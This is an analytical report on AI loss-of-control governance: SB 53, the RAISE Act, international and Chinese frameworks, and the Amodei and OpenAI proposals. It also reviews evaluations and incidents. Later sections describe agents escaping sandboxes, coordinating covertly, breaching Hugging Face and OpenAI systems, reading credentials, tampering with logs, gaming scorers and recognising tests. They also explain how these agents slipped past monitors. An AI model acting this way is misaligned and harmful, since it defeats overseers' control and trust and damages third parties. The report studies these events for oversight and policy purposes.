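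Showing that a model is aligned is harder than showing that it lacks an ability, because alignment concerns what the model would do in situations that haven't arisen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, describes three methods. Fixed tests check for known faults, such as ignoring an explicit refusal of permission, but a model may recognise them as tests. Monitoring real use avoids that problem, but rare faults may take a long time to appear, and the monitors may miss them. In the third method, auditing agents vary a situation repeatedly to find a version in which the model misbehaves. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or made up records to replace lost ones. An audit that finds nothing doesn't rule out misbehaviour that other agents or more computing power might find.

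Containment doesn't depend on the model's motives, so it is the natural fallback when there is little evidence that the model is aligned. But a model too capable to be judged safe on the grounds of inability is also more likely to find a way out. It is also hard to contain a model and keep it useful. OpenAI can keep a model in training off the internet, but an agent that answers staff messages and edits the source code needs access to both.

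InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman go further, arguing that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. This is plausible, because people check alignment and containment by following what a model does, and at some level of ability they could no longer do so. Well before models reach that level, a developer relying on this second strategy has to keep renewing its evidence. OpenAI warns that what established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so a company that shortens the time between generations has less time to build each new case.

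## State laws, international pledges and Chinese frameworks

A company can loosen its own rules when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it ended its promise to pause. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, still allows this, but it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also sets one definition, for all developers, of which failures of control matter.

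### How SB 53 treats loss of control

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model must report serious incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write a framework. A well-funded start-up with less revenue could therefore train a very capable model without having to explain how it plans to keep the model under control.

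A framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines by both harm and conduct. The harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed to it in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
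- by evading the control of its developer or user.

California law therefore treats loss of control as a possible cause of catastrophe rather than a catastrophe in itself. If a model copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing, that would not count as a catastrophe, but the developer would still have had to consider beforehand whether such an escape could foreseeably lead to one.

The $1 billion figure is close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start to use the term loss of control, but an escaped agent that destroyed $1.2 billion of property would be a catastrophe under the law and only a "deviation" on their scale. The requirement that the damage come from a "single incident" matters more than this difference. If agents at 2,000 companies each did $1 million of damage over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court would probably treat the damage as 2,000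 small incidents. The gradual handover of decisions to AI falls outside the definition for the same reason.

SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or "evading". Carlucci and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code gives a definition complete enough to guide consistent oversight. California's harm threshold partly makes up for this, because counting 50 casualties does not require a precise definition of control. The threshold is less useful to a developer deciding in advance which behaviour to test for.

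### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and another is injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights. The remaining two concern control:

- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

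Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. Without this exemption, developers would have to report their own successful red-teaming, which would give them a reason to do less of it. The exemption does not cover deception during a test of something else, such as the model's skill at chemistry.

If a model copies its weights to a rented server with every step in the logs, and nobody gets hurt, the developer has nothing to report in California. If the model first edits the logs to hide the transfer, the developer probably does. The EU Code treats both as reportable cases of self-exfiltration, with a five-day deadline. California's rule has some logic, since a model that hides what it is doing is more worrying than one that doesn't. But a regulator can learn just as much about the developer's security from an escape the model didn't hide.

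A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

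### Internal use, and what the law leaves out

SB 53 is stronger than the EU Code on models that never leave the company. Its requirements for internal use apply even if the developer doesn't plan to sell the model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. Every three months, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

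A developer can easily perform this duty badly, because the state does not prescribe the tests and the developer may propose a different schedule if it is reasonable. If a company does little assessment, its summaries will contain little. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents don't name anyone inside a company as responsible for the risk assessments or the quarterly summaries. They consider this gap especially important because the law requires both, so outsiders should be able to check who does them.

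The law does not mention self-improvement. The closest conduct it lists is evasion of control, so a developer's AI could reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement without creating an incident to report, as long as staff could still stop the agents doing the research.

This omission is defensible. Legislators wanted harms that a court could recognise, and a fast research programme injures nobody by itself. If self-improvement mainly brings other dangers closer, a law that covers those dangers may seem enough. The weakness of this defence is timing, because the state would not learn from SB 53's requirements that the pace of research had doubled between one quarterly summary and the next.

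A developer can fill the gap in its own framework, as OpenAI did by listing self-improvement under loss of control. But developers have a bad incentive to say less in their frameworks, because they then take on fewer legal duties.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that aligned most of its text with California's law. The main differences concern enforcement.

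| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with customers in both states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour limit. This is an improvement for fast-moving incidents, although a company can delay the start of the 72 hours by taking longer to decide what happened. New York's new office will also assess large developers and report every year, so the state will have staff whose job is to understand these companies.

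The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but this ban was removed in negotiations. The bill also counted as a safety incident any case in which a model acted on its own rather than at a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This definition did not require injury or deception, so it would probably have covered the model that copied itself openly.

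Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and each additional state strengthens the companies' case for one national rule. In November 2025, OpenAI's *ai progress and recommendations* objected to a "50-state patchwork", but only for AI roughly as capable as it was then, which it distinguished from superintelligence. The objection is reasonable where states require different paperwork for the same purpose, but it has less force here because California and New York require nearly the same things, and a company can meet both by following the stricter one. According to Stix and colleagues, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. That would give the federal government its own evidence, which neither state law does.

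### Pledges between countries and scientists

International texts mentioned self-copying and self-improvement well before any state law did. In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers, after talks they called the Hiroshima process. The code lists risks that developers should test for, including models that copy themselves or train other models.

The clause about training other models is far-sighted but too vague to apply. Developers routinely use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and this is not generally considered dangerous. The code gives no threshold at which training another model becomes dangerous. It is also voluntary, and developers need to consider the listed risks only "as appropriate". Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code,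 so outsiders can at least compare their claims.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 require thresholds but leave each company to choose the hazards. The day after the companies made these commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in a statement that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by replicating without explicit human approval. The ministers hoped to develop proposals on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced none, and each signatory still sets its own thresholds.

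The clearest limit on autonomous replication or improvement came from scientists who had no power to enforce it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

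The Beijing rule is strict because it requires both human approval and human assistance. If a company's managers approved a project in which AI built its successor from start to finish, the project would still violate the rule because no one had assisted. The Beijing text therefore prohibits full recursive self-improvement even when everyone in charge wants it. It permits approved self-improvement at any speed, provided that people still contribute something. But it doesn't specify how much they must contribute, so an employee who presses a button once a week would count as assisting.

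The words "able to" cause a different problem because they prohibit a capability, whether or not a system ever uses it. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a Meta model had copied itself in 50% of trials and an Alibaba model in 90%, and argued that AI had already crossed the red line. That was true on a literal reading, but the researchers had asked the models to replicate and had given them tools and access to their own files on the same machine. A rule that treated this as equivalent to escaping from a guarded data centre would have prohibited many ordinary models, and developers would soon have ignored it.

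A later meeting of the same group, in Shanghai in 2025, addressed loss of control in general. Its statement, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes one or more general-purpose systems operating "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". This description is closer to Bengio's definition than to the EU's, and no incident so far would meet it.

### What the Chinese frameworks add

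China's official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025. It adds preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. It also says that nobody can rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with people for control.

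This language is more dramatic than any in an American statute, but it has little immediate effect on developers because the framework is guidance and sets no level of self-copying or automated research at which a company must stop. It suggests grading risks by a system's purpose, its intelligence and its number of users, which suits a regulator who is thinking mostly about products. A research model used by only 200 employees would score low on scale, even though self-improvement would begin in internal research.

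Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework uses two lines to sort models into three zones. Below the *yellow line*, an early warning, a developer can deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Above the *red line*, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

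The Shanghai framework assesses each danger by the setting in which the model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. When a model acts on its own, the source of the threat is the model itself. The framework lists "uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development" as a separate danger, alongside self-replication and strategic deception. In this respect it is closer to OpenAI's framework than to SB 53 or the EU Code.

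Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published test results, which makes its lines easier to judge than thresholds published without them. In July 2025 it tested Chinese and American models, and none crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and strategic deception, but none crossed the one for uncontrolled AI research. An update in February 2026 added harder tests, including self-replication with limited resources and agents that change their behaviour as they build up their own memory and tools.

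The first round provides little information about the models of late 2026, and the laboratory also develops models, so it has a stake in the results. Still, it applied the same lines to several developers' models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each assess their own models against their own thresholds, so nobody can rank the results. The Shanghai approach shows that a common scale is feasible without a treaty. But the framework is voluntary, so it cannot make another Chinese company suspend anything.

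### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary pledges to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

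The accord's main advantage is that it covers companies such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code and whose 2025 framework had no measure of loss of control. Any promise of outside auditing from Meta is a step forward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) also credits the accord with supporting something close to the embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic had already promised.

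The argument against the accord is that companies are least likely to keep voluntary promises when those promises matter most. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomes initiatives of this kind but argues that one company breaking its word would be enough to put the public at risk. The accord would not stop a company from dropping a promise for fear of losing ground to competitors, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

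### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

Two proposals at the end of November tried to address this competition problem. One, Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, called for shared limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards at each threshold.

Their post follows an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he called on developers to agree on measures of progress, and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses a threshold. OpenAI had already asked in September for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. The company is also working hard to bring about the self-improvement it wants to limit. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher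 among its main goals, together with finding ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement loop.

OpenAI's experience supports the case for common thresholds. In September it paused training of its most capable models, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Starting with monitoring is also sensible, because people can test whether a monitor catches misconduct but not whether a model is "too intelligent".

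Critics doubt that the limits would have any effect. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls them a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair, because the post contains no number and allows the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that they may also rise as human capabilities grow. If "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, every better tool would raise the limit for the next one. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

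OpenAI also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and it asks other companies to make the same commitment. Companies seem very unlikely to refuse, or to admit breaking the commitment. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more useful because a government could write it into law with concrete thresholds.

Without government involvement, an agreement between AI companies might even be illegal, because competitors who jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a risk that labs can reduce. A statute that imposed the same thresholds on every company would reduce it further, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

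### Amodei's proposed legislation

Amodei published his proposal on the same day, a few hours earlier, and asks Congress for exactly that kind of statute. In June he had wanted mandatory testing for four dangers, including loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. By November he also wanted limits on pace. His five principles, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* sets out, are:

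- compulsory risk assessments, for training and internal use as well as for release;
- testing by government agencies or authorised third parties, with the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk;
- evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors;
- power for regulators to block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safeguards have not kept up.

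Companies would stay liable for harm even if they had followed the rules, according to InfoCom. The federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stand. When most companies ask for a national standard, they mean one that states could not exceed.

The waiting period is the first proposal from a leading developer that would apply directly to the loop of self-improvement. Take the example from earlier in which the first model takes 12 months to build and each later one takes two-thirds as long. Ten models then take about 35 months. If a three-month wait followed each of the first nine, and nobody did any research in the meantime, the total would be

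35 + 9 × 3 = 62 months

and no generation could ever follow the last in less than three months. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models would carry on working during each wait. But the newest model could not speed up its own replacement until people had had time to study it. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days, which in the same example would add about four months. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, so a similar one would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and perhaps a short red-teaming exercise.

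The rule would need careful drafting. The waiting period starts when training ends, but developers keep training their models in small steps, so a company could use an unfinished version for research and call the final one a minor update. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay. The exemption is sensible because delaying safety research would defeat the rule's purpose. But an agent that repairs a faulty training environment makes the next model both safer and more capable, so someone would have to decide whether that counts as safety work.

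Some opponents think the plan gives away too much power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that Amodei talks a great deal about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. A regulator with the power to block training could abuse it or make bad decisions, so the law should allow appeals. The worry about newcomers is weaker if the rules apply only to the most capable models, which no small company can afford to train.

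The objection most likely to succeed in Washington is that China could catch up. InfoCom reports that Trump has used this danger to argue for lighter rules. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's own estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. A company that releases two generations a year and waits 90 days after each would wait up to six months a year, which could use up a six-month lead within a year.

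Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he wants Congress to pass to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. He would also cut off remote access from China to data centres. The domestic part of his plan depends on these controls working. If smuggling or Chinese-made chips defeated them, Congress would come under pressure to shorten the waits, perhaps just as models were becoming most dangerous.

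Other critics think the plan is far too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). With a ban, legislators would not have to decide which safeguards are good enough, and companies could not negotiate a way around it. But legislators would still have to define when a system is too powerful, which is the same measurement problem that OpenAI's limits face. Amodei rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

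Amodei's position is another reason for doubt. He argues that Anthropic can encourage better practice at other companies by leading the field, but admits that leading also speeds the field up. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to Amodei's September essay on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and doubted that such an industry should police itself.

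The November proposal partly meets Karpf's objection, because it asks for the government to have the power to stop a model. Like OpenAI's, it leaves the capability thresholds for someone else to write. By contrast, a court could establish from dates in a log that a company had broken Amodei's waiting period, without anyone first agreeing on how intelligent a model is or how much of the research it did.

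## Whether the tests and safeguards work

Amodei's waiting period would help only if testers found real dangers during it. Most thresholds have the same weakness, because they have no effect until a test shows that a model has crossed them. In 2026 some tests became too easy for models, and models recognised others as tests. Agents from several companies also broke into real computer systems during tests that should have contained them.

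### What tests of ability can prove

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on each part of self-replication in a controlled environment. The parts include obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of storage, starting a working copy on another machine and keeping that copy running. Models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

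A pass shows that a model can do one part when someone asks it to. It doesn't show that the model could complete the whole sequence. If a model succeeded at each of four parts 60% of the time, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four in

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or 13% of attempts. An average can also hide a step at which models nearly always fail. When the institute published a set of these tasks in 2025 under the name RepliBench, models could already rent servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. Still, 13% is not very reassuring. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%, and a developer may run thousands of agents at once.

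METR's time horizon is the best-known public measure of how much work a model can do alone, so people often use it as a proxy for research ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

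The measure has reached a ceiling because testers can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the model often fails, and METR has few tasks long enough for that. Suppose a set contained five tasks of more than 16 hours. A model that solved three would score 60%, and one more lucky success would raise that to 80%, which could move the estimated horizon by days. A developer that had set a threshold at a 40-hour horizon couldn't tell whether its model had crossed it.

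Some failures appear only when people use a model for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. The response was sensible, but staff had discovered the danger by using the model.

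### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's tendencies is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. One run can't establish that training usually has this effect. The true rate may also be higher than measured, because researchers can count only the cases in which the model gives some sign of recognition.

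Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised about 2% of tests at the start of such a run and about 20% at the end, testers would see its failure rate fall from 4.9% to 4.0%. The model would appear to have improved by almost a fifth, although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

Researchers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test or has bad intentions. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. This weakens both testing and monitoring, because a model that leaves a plan out of its reasoning during a test can do the same in use.

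To avoid making the problem worse, OpenAI doesn't change the model's reward or remove the example when its monitors flag something in training. It keeps graders from seeing the model's reasoning for the same reason. But if the flagged behavior earned a high score, training still reinforces it, so OpenAI has to correct it some other way.

### Predicting failures from smaller tests

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine many such tests into a warning that appears before control is lost. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks, grouped under three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They then multiplied the three scores, so a model with 0.5 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would get

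0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

The score is the product of three factors, on the idea that loss of control requires all of them. If any factor is zero, the score is zero. The models' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

To check the scores, the researchers wrote 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 versions of each. The scenarios covered agents that alter their own training, sabotage rival agents, pursue hidden aims, or team up to get around restrictions. A model failed a case only if it completed the harmful act and a monitor running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

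That is a strong result, but it comes from only 13 models, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as unrelated and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The score was much worse at predicting which model would fail in which scenario, with a correlation of 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation.

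The scenarios are also further from real loss of control than their names suggest. In one published example, the model was instructed to keep a hidden copy of malicious code that it should have destroyed. Obeying that instruction is closer to misuse than to a model acting on its own motive. Huang and colleagues accept that they need more realistic simulations. The models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

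The study's findings on the separate factors are more useful. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed considerably more often. A tier based only on capability, which the EU Code permits, would have put them together. The average scores were 0.71 for recognising the situation, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotaging controls. Most models could apparently tell that someone was watching but rarely acted on it. This is reassuring about current models, but it is a poor reason to rely on future ones, because models already seem to have the ability to recognise when they are being watched.

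Retraining one model on its worst tendencies cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, and telling the monitor what to look for brought the rate down to 22%, still about two-thirds of the original.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well agents could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see their full ability, and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. The agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The main events in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

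| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet despite restrictions | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Took over the package store | Received a security alert, but decided not to stop the test |
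| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the takeover, closed the known gaps and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Received an alert, then found the link to Hugging Face |

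Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible on 20 July, 55 days after they first reached the internet. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents with those credentials may be able to disable the tool, so OpenAI could no longer count monitoring as a separate layer of protection.

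Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident and looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

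Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

The agents also worked as a group, with one assigning jobs to hundreds of others and some giving up their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. The time horizon and the self-replication tasks measure agents working alone, so they may underestimate what a developer's models can do when thousands run at once.

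The investigation did not cover the events in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information. Agents had also tampered with the record, leaving at least one false entry in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though the researchers saw only minor tampering.

One of OpenAI's own rules should have applied before any of this. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had given that rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. In February, critics had accused the company of skipping those safeguards for an earlier model. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that could also act alone for long periods, according to *AI safety experts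 say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). That reply became much harder to repeat after agents had worked independently for days. OpenAI might still argue that a test is not "internal deployment", but then the rule would not have covered its most dangerous use of the models.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had configured wrongly. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the public heard of it. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious software that one model published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's risk reports cover models that do damage on their own initiative, but set no rating at which tests must stop. The EU Code's rules on containing models and reporting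 serious breaches were more concrete, but may not have applied to models in testing.

Outsiders revealed other cases. In May OpenAI's agents found they could write to a German-language programming wiki from an environment meant to give them read-only internet access. They used it as another message board and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). thezvi's *What Also Happened* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about possible incidents by late September. Counts of known incidents therefore depend heavily on how far back a company has searched its records.

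In a controlled comparison, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody outside the simulation was at risk, and the testers had set out to observe this behaviour. The higher rate doesn't prove that Astra was more inclined to attack, because a less capable model may try just as often and fail. The EU Code's tiers should still include this kind of evidence.

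OpenAI's breach of 20 September went better. A model in training found a misconfiguration that let it reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The full stop took about two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after detection. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. In this case, OpenAI had followed its own August rule that monitors must cover all training with tools.

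### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI ran the new monitoring on recorded activity from the July attack to see whether it would have caught the agents. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to step in.

The result is encouraging because a warning 30 hours ahead leaves a reasonable margin even against agents that work quickly. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of Hugging Face* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Unnamed people familiar with the attack said a talented human hacker would typically have needed a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

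But OpenAI had studied the July records closely and improved its detection of this type of behaviour with hindsight, so catching the same behaviour again is little evidence of how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar. No outsider has published a check of the replay, and OpenAI hasn't published the monitors' detection rates. The agents in the recording also couldn't react to the new system. If they had known about it, they might have hidden their messages better, as they had tried to do with their transcripts.

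Staff also have to act on an alert. They received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, traced it to agents using the message board, and let the test continue. That was far more notice than the replay would have given them. The replay measures when a warning would have appeared, but the failure in June was in how staff responded.

Diario TI reports that false alarms still limit when OpenAI can alert staff. Only alerts from the most advanced training go out at any hour, while those from other work go out during working hours. The July agents were in a test rather than a training run, and one of the escapes happened on the night of Thursday 9 July. Under those arrangements, staff might not have seen the alert until Friday morning. They would still have had most of a day to respond, but an alert about an escape on a Friday night could have gone unread until Monday.

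False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are rare. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 is dangerous and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even if the monitor never misses an attack, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Further automated checks can remove most of the false alarms, but each check may also dismiss a real attack.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the monitoring for three weeks from 21 July. They found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic that monitors should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that agents could sometimes delay review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, with one repair still under way in late October. METR first wrote that OpenAI had fixed them all and had to correct this, which illustrates how much outside testers depend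 on what a company tells them.

### Containment failures or losses of control

These incidents can reasonably be seen as containment failures, which would make them evidence mainly of careless testing and only weak evidence about the products people use. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, removed their usual restrictions and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. It had also left them a way out through a shared service. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the agents' access to that service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

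Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they continued. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined the attack. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Their permission to attack a test program clearly did not extend to attacking a company, and their reasoning showed that they understood this.

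OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this. In one case an agent exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and received full credit. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an online commentary, points out that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during training. A better sandbox would not change that tendency, and the commentary raises the concern that OpenAI confuses treating the symptoms of misalignment with reducing it.

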